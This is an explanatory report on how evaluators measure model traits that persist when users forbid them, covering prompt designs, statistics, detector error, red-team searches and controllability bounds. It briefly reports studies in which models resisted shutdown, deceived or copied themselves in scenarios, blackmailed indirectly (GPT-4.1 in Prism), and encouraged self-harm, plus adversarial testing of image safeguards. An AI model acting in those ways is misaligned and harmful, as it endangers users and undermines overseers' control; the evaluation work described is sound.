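# Measuring model behaviours that persist regardless of what the user asks for

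## Which parts of an output come from the user and which from the model

Generative AI systems respond to a written request, called the prompt. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, writes text, an image model makes pictures, and an AI agent uses a language model to take steps on a computer, such as editing files or sending messages. In all of these systems, the prompt accounts for only part of the output. If a user asks for a poem about the sea, the subject comes from the user, but the rhyme scheme, the length and details such as gulls come from somewhere else.

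To study which parts of an output come from the user and which from the model, evaluators break the output into traits. A trait is a feature that a person or program can mark as present or absent, such as a word, an object in an image, or an action like deleting a file. The rule, model or person that does the marking is called the detector. With a detector, evaluators can count how often a trait appears when the user asks for it, when the user doesn't mention it, and when the user forbids it.

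The counts are relevant to disputes over who should answer for an output that somebody objects to. Three parties are usually involved. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it in a product, and the user writes the request. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's documents use "developer" for a business customer who builds an application on its models, but this report calls that customer a deployer.

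### The path of one request

Suppose a furniture retailer offers a design assistant that runs on another company's image model. A customer types "an empty living room with no elephant in it", and the assistant returns a picture with an elephant beside the window. The elephant could have come from several sources.

The user's prompt is the obvious source of an elephant in the output, since it contains the word "elephant", although only to rule the animal out. The model's input may also include earlier messages, saved preferences and memories of past chats. It may also leave out things the user assumes are there. OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, notes in its October 2025 edition that ChatGPT cuts long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts the model still processes,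 so a prohibition from an hour ago may no longer be in the input.

The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. The retailer might have written "add a playful animal to every scene". Customers usually cannot see these instructions. OpenAI may also insert its own hidden messages above the system prompt, and it warns that deployers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

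In many image products, a language model expands a short prompt into a fuller description before the image model draws anything. The thinking mode that OpenAI describes in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can also search the web and reason about the task, so even a bare request can lead to a carefully researched picture. The image model therefore works from material that the user never wrote, and an error in the expansion can drop a "no" from the user's request.

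The model's weights come next. They are numbers, fixed during training, that determine which outputs are likely for a given input. They contain everything the model has learned about living rooms and elephants, including associations that nobody intended.

Chance also plays a part. For each input, the weights assign probabilities to the possible outputs, and the system draws one at random. A customer who sends the same words again may therefore get a room without an elephant. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks less likely outputs.

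Last, a filter may inspect the finished output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks. A language model screens the request before it reaches the image model, a monitor examines all text and images going in, and the same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Such a filter can remove a trait from the output, but it can also add one, the notice that no picture is available.

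*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how hard these layers can be to separate. It investigates why OpenAI's language models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI first found a link to the system prompt for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered, whose hidden instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which implies about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

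The Nerdy prompt was only part of the cause. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers that mentioned these creatures above answers to the same problem that did not. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. By then the trait was in the weights. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions to reduce mentions of goblins, and published a command that lets users remove the line. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same weights and get different numbers of goblin mentions, depending on whether that line, which most users never read, is present.

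### Elicited, default and persistent traits

An elicited trait appears because the user asked for it or the input led to it. A default trait appears when the user neither asks for it nor forbids it. A persistent trait still appears, at a stated rate, when the user forbids it.

If a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", the word is elicited, because the question leads to it. If a user asks for somewhere in Europe to spend a weekend and the model suggests Paris, the word is a default trait. If a user asks for the capital of France but tells the model not to use the word "Paris", and the model uses it anyway, the trait is persistent. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) opens with this last case, then tests 2,500 similar prompts on one small language model. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers where the model would have been unlikely to use it without the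 instruction, and in 44% where it would have been very likely to.

The same distinctions apply to images. An elephant in a picture is elicited if the prompt asks for "an elephant at a waterhole", a default trait if the prompt asks only for "the savanna at dusk", and persistent if the prompt asks for a living room with no elephant in it.

The two traits probably persist for different reasons. Without the instruction, the question about France would almost always have produced "Paris", so the instruction has to overcome a strong existing tendency. Pictures of living rooms hardly ever contain elephants, so this one most likely has an elephant because the prompt named the animal. Forbidding each trait may well make "Paris" less common and elephants more common, even though both still appear. Evaluators distinguish such cases by comparing outputs from prompts that don't mention the trait, ask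 for it, forbid it, or only name it.

Taken literally, the claim that a model does something "regardless of what the user asks" covers every possible input, and nobody can test every input. Evaluators can test a list of wordings on one version of a model under one set of standing instructions, so calling a trait persistent is always shorthand for a narrower result. One wording that reliably removes the trait refutes the general claim, but even a thousand wordings that fail to remove it leave open whether the next would work. OpenAI states a similar limit on its image safety results, which apply to a fixed set of test prompts and to the model and safeguards it evaluated. The version matters too, since the frequency of the goblins changed from one release to the next.

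The rate also matters because outputs vary by chance. If a trait appears in a share *p* of outputs to a given prompt, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Rana drew 16 answers for each prompt, and with that many tries, a trait with a rate of 5% has about a 56% chance of appearing at least once. A user who keeps trying will probably see even a rare failure, and one screenshot of it can't show whether the rate is 5% or 95%.

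### Three reasons why a forbidden trait appears

A trait may persist because the model is unable to produce the alternative. An image model whose training pictures showed an object in only one position may draw it that way however the request is worded. OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to set aside an instruction that exceeds its capabilities, but the model should be open about this and carry out the remaining instructions.

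In other cases, the model can produce the alternative but still does not follow the instruction. Rana's results are mostly of this kind. Among prompts where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 80% without the instruction, the model's most likely answer avoided the word in 465 cases and contained it in 438. The instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the first group and only 0.19 in the second. The model can evidently avoid a word that it would otherwise be very likely to produce, but in about half of these cases it did not. The test is severe, though, because each prompt asked for a one-word answer and then banned the best one, which put the user's own instructions in conflict.

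It is easy to confuse a model that cannot leave out a trait with one that can but fails to follow the instruction. A single output without the trait proves that the model can leave it out, but even many outputs with the trait are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better-worded prompt might work. Often, a model is said to be unable to avoid a trait only because nobody has yet found such a prompt.

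Failures to follow instructions have ordinary causes. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists four reasons why its models do not yet fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec, it can accidentally teach unwanted behaviour, as happened with the goblins, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that produce the wrong behaviour in other situations.

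The third reason a forbidden trait appears is that the system's maker decided that users may not switch it off.

### Persistence by design

Refusals are the most familiar example, since a chatbot will still refuse some requests even when the user tells it not to. Developers measure how well refusals hold by trying to get past them. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden picture. Results varied by subject. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts to get sexual content, while 90.4% of political prompts led to an acceptable picture. Because OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult, the 1.09% does not indicate how often ordinary users see forbidden images.

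Provenance marks are a less noticeable trait that persists across prompts. Pictures made with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API carry both Content Credentials, a record attached to the file, and SynthID, a watermark in the image itself, according to OpenAI's help page. People cannot see the watermark, but a program can detect it, so it counts as a trait. OpenAI began extending its provenance work to text in the European Union in October 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). If a product marks every picture whatever the prompt, checking that the marking step runs is enough, and an evaluator has little need to try hundreds of wordings.

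The Model Spec is OpenAI's broadest statement of what users may and may not change. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition groups its guidance under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and deployers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

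The mechanism is a ranking of instructions by authority. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, so the levels OpenAI set out in 2025 still apply. The last column of the table translates them into this report's terms.

| Level | Source of the instruction | Can the user switch it off? | If the trait survives the user's prohibition |
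|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | No | OpenAI designed it to |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in hidden messages | No | OpenAI designed it to |
| Developer | The deployer, or a default in the Spec | No | The deployer chose it or left it in place |
| User | A default in the Spec | Yes, by an explicit instruction | The model has failed, unless the deployer fixed the trait |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Yes, even by implication | The model has failed, unless the deployer fixed the trait |

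Refusing to help build a bomb is a firm boundary, so the model should refuse however the request is worded. Objectivity is a user-level default. A user may ask the model to argue one side, but the model should not take a side merely because the user seems to want it. Avoiding swear words is a guideline, and a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override it.

A behaviour can move between these levels without any change to a model's weights. Mowshowitz points out that in the October revision, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level. Formally, an explicit instruction can now remove a caution that no user could previously override, though Mowshowitz also relays an assessment that little changes in practice.

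Persistence that a developer designed should be measured in the same way as any other kind. An evaluator forbids the trait, or tries to talk the system out of it, and counts how often it still appears. For an unintended trait, such as stray mentions of goblins, the best rate is zero, whereas the developer wants a safety boundary to hold on close to 100% of the requests it is meant to stop. The evaluator should also count how often the boundary stops requests that the rules allow. Neither rate settles whether the rule behind the boundary is a good one, and people can debate that properly only if they know the rule exists.

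OpenAI writes that one purpose of publishing the Spec is to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The Spec only partly does this, because it covers the model but not other layers of the product, such as monitoring and policy enforcement. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI promised to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products. It encourages deployers to do the same but does not require it. A customer of the furniture retailer who cannot get rid of the elephant may therefore have no way to find out whether the retailer asked for it.

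## Testing whether an instruction changes the output

Comparing outputs across prompts can distinguish elicited, default and persistent traits only if the prompts differ only in their instructions about the trait.

### Four versions of one prompt

The evaluator first chooses a trait and a detector, and fixes the detector's rule before looking at any outputs. Suppose the trait is a dash used as punctuation, which a short program can find. The rule must specify whether a hyphen between two spaces counts, since a model told to avoid long dashes may switch to short ones.

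The evaluator then writes a set of ordinary requests, say 200, and gives each one four endings. The table uses the request "Explain how tides work in about 150 words" and adds results for a second trait, emoji, whose endings mention emoji instead of dashes. The percentages are invented.

| Condition | Ending added to the request | Outputs with a dash (invented) | Outputs with an emoji (invented) |
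|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 40% | 2% |
| Request | "Use at least one dash." | 95% | 90% |
| Prohibition | "Do not use any dashes." | 12% | 2% |
| Mention | "Editors have long disagreed about dashes." | 45% | 2% |

The model answers each version of the prompt several times, with the same model version, temperature and system prompt throughout. The base rate is the share of outputs from the neutral prompt that contain the trait. Rana's study of forbidden words used the neutral and prohibition conditions, and the prompts in each pair differed only by the sentence "Do not use the word [word]."

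The request condition checks that the experiment works, because if the model rarely produced a dash when asked, a low rate after a prohibition would be weak evidence of obedience. The difference in rates between the request and neutral conditions is also used to estimate the probability of causation, which is the chance that an output has its trait because the user asked for it.

Results are hard to interpret without a neutral condition. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested whether a short ending to the prompt changes how often Qwen3 models resist shutdown, deceive or copy themselves in written scenarios. One 30-billion-parameter model showed such behaviour in 81.69% of answers when the ending encouraged it and 2.82% when the ending forbade it. The wording matters, but the published results include no neutral rate for comparison. A neutral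 rate of 80% would mean that the prohibition removed nearly all of the behaviour, while a rate of 3% would mean that the encouragement produced nearly the whole gap.

Refusals also rose, from 12.68% of answers with the encouraging ending to 19.72% with the forbidding one. Evaluators should count refusals separately, because a refusal avoids the trait without giving the user the answer they wanted.

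### Suppression and the persistence ratio

Two numbers summarise the effect of a prohibition. Suppression is the base rate minus the rate in the prohibition condition. The persistence ratio is the rate in the prohibition condition divided by the base rate.

For dashes, suppression is 40 − 12 = 28 percentage points and the persistence ratio is 12/40 = 0.30. For emoji, suppression is zero and the ratio is 1.0, because the prohibition has no effect on them. Ranking by the ratio alone would make emoji the bigger problem, even though they appear in only 2% of answers when the user forbids them, compared with 12% for dashes.

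Suppression alone is also misleading. It can't exceed the base rate, so even a perfectly obeyed ban on emoji would score only 2 points. A suppression score of 28 points could mean a fall from 40% to 12% or from 98% to 70%, and in the second case most people who forbade the trait would still get it.

The ratio is unusable when the base rate is near zero. If none of the neutral living-room pictures contained an elephant and 5% of the "no elephant" pictures did, suppression would be −5 points, meaning the prohibition backfired, and the ratio would require dividing by zero. It is safest to publish all four rates with their counts, so readers can calculate whichever summary they need.

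### Naming the trait and forbidding it

A prohibition both names a trait and forbids it, and these can have opposite effects. The mention condition helps to separate them. In the invented figures, naming dashes raises their rate from 40% to 45%, and forbidding them lowers it by about 33 points, from 45% to 12%. Five of those points offset the increase from naming. This assumes that naming has the same effect in both conditions, which may not be true. Mentioning emoji doesn't change their rate, so naming them probably isn't why they persist.

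*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral texts with matched texts that included the instruction "do not mention [word]". It took the word's probability directly from the model instead of counting outputs. The score is the average of log *P*(word | neutral text) − log *P*(word | prohibition). A negative score means the prohibition made the word more likely. The study also placed up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text between the instruction and the point of measurement, because a prohibition that works in the next sentence may fail a page later.

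Such a comparison can show that a prohibition backfired, but not whether it backfired because it named the forbidden word. The same limit applies to Rana's finding that the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) used a fuller design, with prompts that left a concept out, mentioned it, forbade it by name, forbade it by description, or forbade something unrelated. The unrelated ban is a useful addition to the four conditions. If "do not use emoji" also reduces dashes, then part of the apparent effect of "do not use dashes" comes from receiving any prohibition. The study looked for traces of the concept inside the model as well as in its output. In one internal measurement, the traces faded in the model's later layers after a prohibition but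 stayed strong after a mention. Comparing the prohibition only with prompts that left the concept out could not have revealed this difference.

A single prohibition tests only one wording, so evaluators should try several. For dashes, these might include "Leave out all dashes" and "I dislike dashes, please avoid them". At least one should tell the model what to do instead, such as "Use commas", which cannot prompt the model to use dashes by mentioning them. If this wording removed every dash while "no dashes" left them in 12% of answers, users would have a way to avoid dashes, and the fault would lie in how the model handles one kind of instruction. Rana suggests positive wordings and category-wide bans, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but did not test them.

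If an evaluator tries ten wordings, the one with the lowest rate probably got there partly by luck, so the evaluator should measure it again on new outputs. Relying on the original outputs would be what statisticians call circular analysis, and Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues took explicit measures against it in *Propensity Inference*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute. Even a long list of wordings covers only part of the reachable set, the outputs that some allowed input could produce.

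### How much the outputs can prove

With 200 requests and ten answers to each, an evaluator has 2,000 outputs per condition, but they contain less information than 2,000 independent outputs would, because answers to the same request tend to be similar. For example, a request for a dramatic story may produce dashes nearly every time and a request for a shopping list almost never, so after the first few answers to either request, more answers add little information.

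*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one cluster. Counting each output separately makes the margin of error too small, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of outputs per prompt. With ten outputs per prompt, it could be about three times too small.

The loss depends on how similar the outputs for one request are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, which divides the total number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of outputs per request and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten outputs per request, the 2,000 outputs are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about 360 if it is 0.5. An evaluator usually learns more from writing new requests than from collecting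 extra outputs for the same ones.

A method called the bootstrap accounts for the correlation without having to estimate it. The evaluator draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a request is drawn, the evaluator includes all its outputs from all four conditions. The evaluator then recalculates suppression and the persistence ratio, repeats the whole process about 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each measure.

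Rana's current paper resamples prompts this way. Its first version resampled individual outputs, which was one of several errors Rana later corrected. The software library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole clusters automatically, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that makes a similar adjustment.

Reports should also state whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur discusses the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The figure shows how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

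A forbidden trait that never appears in a test may still have a rate above zero. If the trait appears with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. If a model produces no dashes in 300 independent trials, its true rate could therefore still be up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Kaur calculates that a test of 520 prompts would miss a behaviour 59% of the time if its true rate were 0.1%.

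The trials in this rule must be independent. Three hundred answers to three prompts are not 300 independent trials, and Kaur counts a hundred attempts as one trial if the tester rewrites the prompt after reading each answer. Seeing no failures also does not rule out rare ones, so *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* took harmful requests that a small Qwen model had refused 100 times out of 100 and checked whether the model would comply at least once in 100,000 attempts.

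Comparisons of rare traits need especially large samples. Kaur calculates that reliably detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 independent prompts in each group, and the same formula gives about 1,800 for a fall from 2% to 1%. An evaluator with 200 requests therefore couldn't tell whether a ban on emoji had halved the rate of emoji use or done nothing, and the ratio of 1.0 in the invented example would be very weak evidence either way.

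### When the detector makes mistakes

A program can find dashes almost perfectly, but traits such as flattery or a threatening tone need a human or a language model as the detector, and both make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of outputs with the trait that the detector marks correctly, and specificity is the share of outputs without it that the detector correctly leaves unmarked. The measured rate mixes true detections with false alarms:

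measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn this around to recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity produced the invented dash figures, correcting for its errors lowers the 12% rate in the prohibition condition to (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 8.2%, and raises the base rate from 40% to 41.2%. The persistence ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so detector error accounts for a third of the apparent persistence.

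The 2% emoji rate in the neutral, prohibition and mention conditions could consist entirely of false positives, because a detector with 98% specificity marks 2% of outputs even when none contains an emoji. The trait would then appear only when requested, although the equal rates look like perfect persistence. The 90% rate in the request condition doesn't rule this out, because it tests the detector's sensitivity and not its specificity. Somebody has to read the marked outputs to check whether they contain emojis.

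Lee and colleagues show that imperfect detectors overstate low rates and understate high ones. The detector in the dash example overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it. Rates after a prohibition tend to be low, so uncorrected figures will more often overstate persistence than understate it. The correction depends on hand-labelled outputs, and the final interval should include the correction's uncertainty. In one example with a weaker detector, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled outputs to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, even with an unlimited number of test outputs.

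A detector can also miss a persistent behaviour, particularly when an instruction changes the form the behaviour takes. *Prism* describes an automated investigation in which small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail people indirectly, for instance by asking an ally to do it. The test's built-in scorer missed these attempts because it counted blackmail only if the model mentioned its leverage in an email to the victim.

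For this reason, evaluators should check the detector separately in each condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured what happens when researchers apply one correction to answers from two models. Detector quality, calculated as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 for the other's, where 0 is no better than guessing. On these questions, a shared correction could produce a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. A correction shared between neutral and prohibition outputs could similarly make a working instruction look harmful.

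### Finding the layer responsible

Once the rates are reliable, the evaluator can look for the layer that causes the trait by changing one layer at a time. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the deployer's finished product, then to the same model without the deployer's system prompt. If the developer has released the weights, the evaluator can also run the model with no hidden instructions or filters.

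If 40% of answers contain dashes in the product and 38% do without the system prompt, the habit comes mostly from the model. If only 3% do without the system prompt, the habit depends on that prompt. The same comparison is also useful when the user prohibits dashes. If the model obeys "no dashes" on its own but ignores it inside the product, the model is able to comply and something the deployer added is interfering.

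Layers can also act together. A system prompt that calls for literary prose might add dashes only in a model whose training linked literary prose with dashes. Changing either the prompt or the training would then remove the dashes. To detect this, evaluators have to test the layers together as well as separately. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of a model's situation and used statistical models to estimate how much each one affected unsanctioned behaviour.

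In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI reversed it, according to *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

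The baseball question is a neutral prompt, so the exchange shows a default trait. It doesn't show whether Grok would have dropped the subject if a user had told it to. The behaviour started suddenly and ended quickly, which fits a change to the system prompt better than a change to the weights, since the latter would have required new training. However, the detailed explanation comes from xAI itself. IT-Online reported that the company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders with access to the model can use them to ask the same questions with and without a given instruction, as long as the published prompts match those in use.

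### Test prompts and ordinary requests

An evaluator who writes the test prompts can match them to one another exactly, but real users may write quite differently. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts had a textual similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. If a behaviour doesn't appear on one kind of prompt, it could still be common on another, unless there is reason to expect the model to treat the two alike. The real queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble those of actual attackers.

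Companies with access to user conversations can avoid part of this problem. OpenAI takes conversations from its traffic, removes identifying details and has a model answer them again, according to *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, an essay by the non-profit research lab Transluce. This gives a realistic base rate but little evidence about persistence, because few users forbid the trait under study. A sensible compromise is to use real requests as the neutral prompts and add the other three endings to them.

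Rare behaviours may not appear in any sample of manageable size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still fail among billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, and use the highest of these to forecast what will happen at a much larger scale.

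Another approach is to search for prompts that trigger the behaviour. In 2025, Transluce trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that would bring out a specified behaviour in other models. When a behaviour is very rare, almost every attempt fails, and the agent can't tell which failures came close. Transluce addressed this with the propensity bound, which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, describes as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written criterion. The agents used it to guide their search and found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Because it is a lower bound, a high value establishes that the problem exists, but a prompt with a low value may still be unsafe.

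*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes Transluce's later catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour that a single prompt can trigger. The researchers sampled many new responses to estimate how often the behaviours occur, and found that some appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently. Searches also reveal weaknesses in the detector. For example, an early version of the self-harm detector counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Over several rounds, people labelled the results by hand, and a language model revised the detector's rules to match their labels.

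A search has to avoid prompts that ask for the behaviour, since the model may show it only because it was asked to. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to screen out such requests. They also searched for categories of questions instead of single prompts, so that a new user asking something similar would be likely to get the same result. This partly answers the objection, often raised in lawsuits, that a tester contrived the prompt. However, the rate of the behaviour within a category doesn't show how many users ask questions of that kind.

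Most of these searches look for default traits, so a further test is needed to find out whether the traits persist when the user asks for something else. In *WeirdChat*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English prompt about an overcrowded lifeboat. An evaluator could add "Answer in English" to the prompt and count how often the model still replies in Russian. The evaluator would also need to collect new outputs for the original prompt. The search selected that prompt partly because the behaviour happened to appear often, so the rate would probably fall on a second run even without the added instruction. An evaluator who reused the old rate would mistake that fall for an effect of the instruction.

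## Formal measures of how far users can steer a model

Suppression and the persistence ratio describe how a prohibition affects one trait. Other measures cover steerability more broadly, meaning how close users can bring a model to an output that they want and the model can produce. Some come with mathematical guarantees, which makes them attractive in disputes over responsibility, where people want to know whether any user could have got a different result. However, their designers mostly considered requests rather than prohibitions, and a model can score well while keeping a trait that no user can remove.

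### Reachable and controllable sets

Engineers designing an autopilot need to know which positions the aircraft can reach with its controls. *GenCtrl*, a toolkit published by Apple (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), applies this idea from control theory to language and image models. It treats a conversation as a system that a user tries to control. The conversation begins with an opening, *x*₀, such as a greeting. At each turn the user supplies an input, *u*, and the model responds. A detector turns the response into a value, *y*, such as a formality score or the number of cars in a picture.

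The reachable set contains every value that some allowed input can produce from a given opening. If *U* stands for the allowed inputs and *t* for the number of turns, then

*R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = {*y* : some inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ from *U* lead to the value *y* at turn *t*}

For a trait that is either present or absent, this set has at most two members. If it contains only "present", no allowed input can remove the trait from a conversation with that opening.

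The opening matters because asking for "no elephant" might work in a new conversation but fail after a long discussion of elephants. A model is controllable over a range of values if users can reach all of them from every opening. Since one unusual opening could make a model fail this test, Cheng and colleagues also define the *α*-controllable set, the values that users can reach from at least a share 1 − *α* of openings. With *α* = 0.1, that means at least nine in ten openings.

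Nobody can try every input, so the toolkit estimates these sets by sampling. For each opening, the evaluator draws *m* inputs at random and records which values appear. The danger is that a reachable value never turns up, so the evaluator chooses the smallest probability worth detecting, *p*. As in the rule of three, *m* independent samples all miss a value this likely with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *N* possible values, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Keeping that chance below *δ* requires

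*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

The maximum is there because *m* samples cannot cover more than *m* values. The toolkit first divides continuous scores, such as formality, into a finite number of bins.

A trait that is present or absent has *N* = 2. With *δ* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.025)/log(0.95) = 71.9, so the evaluator needs 72 samples. If all 72 outputs contain the trait, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of an output without it is below 5%. The rule of three gives about 60 samples for the same *p*. It requires fewer because it limits the chance of missing one value rather than either of two.

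The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the probability depends on how the evaluator draws the inputs. Suppose one wording in a hundred always removes the elephant and the other 99 never do. Then 1% of outputs from random wordings would have no elephant, and 72 random samples would miss them all about half the time. But a user who knew the right wording could remove the elephant every time. Lowering *p* to 0.1% would make the test much more likely to find such a wording, but would take 3,688 samples.

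### Confidence across many openings

To estimate the controllable set, the evaluator repeats the procedure for *k* openings and keeps only the values that appeared for all of them. If users can reach a value from fewer than 1 − *α* of openings, it survives this process with a probability below (1 − *α*)^*k*. Cheng and colleagues use this to derive the number of openings needed:

*k* ≥ log(*εδ*_C) / log(1 − *α*)

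Here *ε* is the tolerance for values that the estimate wrongly includes, and *δ*_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that tolerance. The estimate also depends on having found the reachable set correctly for every opening, so the confidence levels multiply. If *δ*_R is the accepted chance of error for each opening, the overall confidence is at least

(1 − *δ*_C)(1 − *δ*_R)^*k*

Cheng and colleagues set *α* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.05 in their experiments. If *δ*_C is 0.025, the evaluator needs 64 openings. Taking 72 samples per opening would give 95% confidence about any single opening, but the guarantee for all 64 together would be only 0.975 × 0.95^64, or about 4%. To guarantee 95% overall, the evaluator has to lower *δ*_R from 0.05 to about 0.0004, which takes 166 samples per opening and 10,624 in total. The number of samples per opening only slightly more than doubles because it grows with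 the logarithm of 1/*δ*_R.

Keeping only the values that appear for every opening is also very strict. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate always contains the true *α*-controllable set, but this is not true in general. Suppose users can remove a trait from 95% of openings, so "absent" belongs to the set when *α* = 0.1. The chance that all 64 sampled openings come from that 95% is about 4%, so the estimate would usually leave "absent" out. A value's inclusion in the estimate is therefore good evidence that users can reach it from most openings, but a value may be missing just because one opening failed.

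### Results for text and images

In the formality experiment, three small language models had to write text at a requested formality level between 0 and 1. After each miss, the model received an automatic message giving its score and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

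Feedback did not always bring the text closer to the target. When asked for text that was 96.31% formal, Qwen3-4B began with a passage that scored 99.72%. After three rounds of feedback, its text still scored 99.64%, and its fifth answer was identical to its second. The automatic feedback rejected each of the first four answers as too formal, although all four were within the ten-percentage-point error the toolkit allows when estimating the reachable set.

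Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, users could reach a larger share of the formality range with larger models. But without examples, even the largest model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for text of random formality.

A simpler task shows why averages can mislead. When Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B for an even or an odd number, it was nearly always right on average but still failed the controllability test. The estimate includes only outputs that users can reach from every opening, so the samples from at least one opening must have lacked either even or odd numbers.

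Image models had trouble with counting and placement. The prompts covered 80 kinds of object and asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. When the prompt specified one of five positions, the models tended to put the object in the centre. FLUX-s could put objects in all five positions, but was far from reliable at putting them in the one requested.

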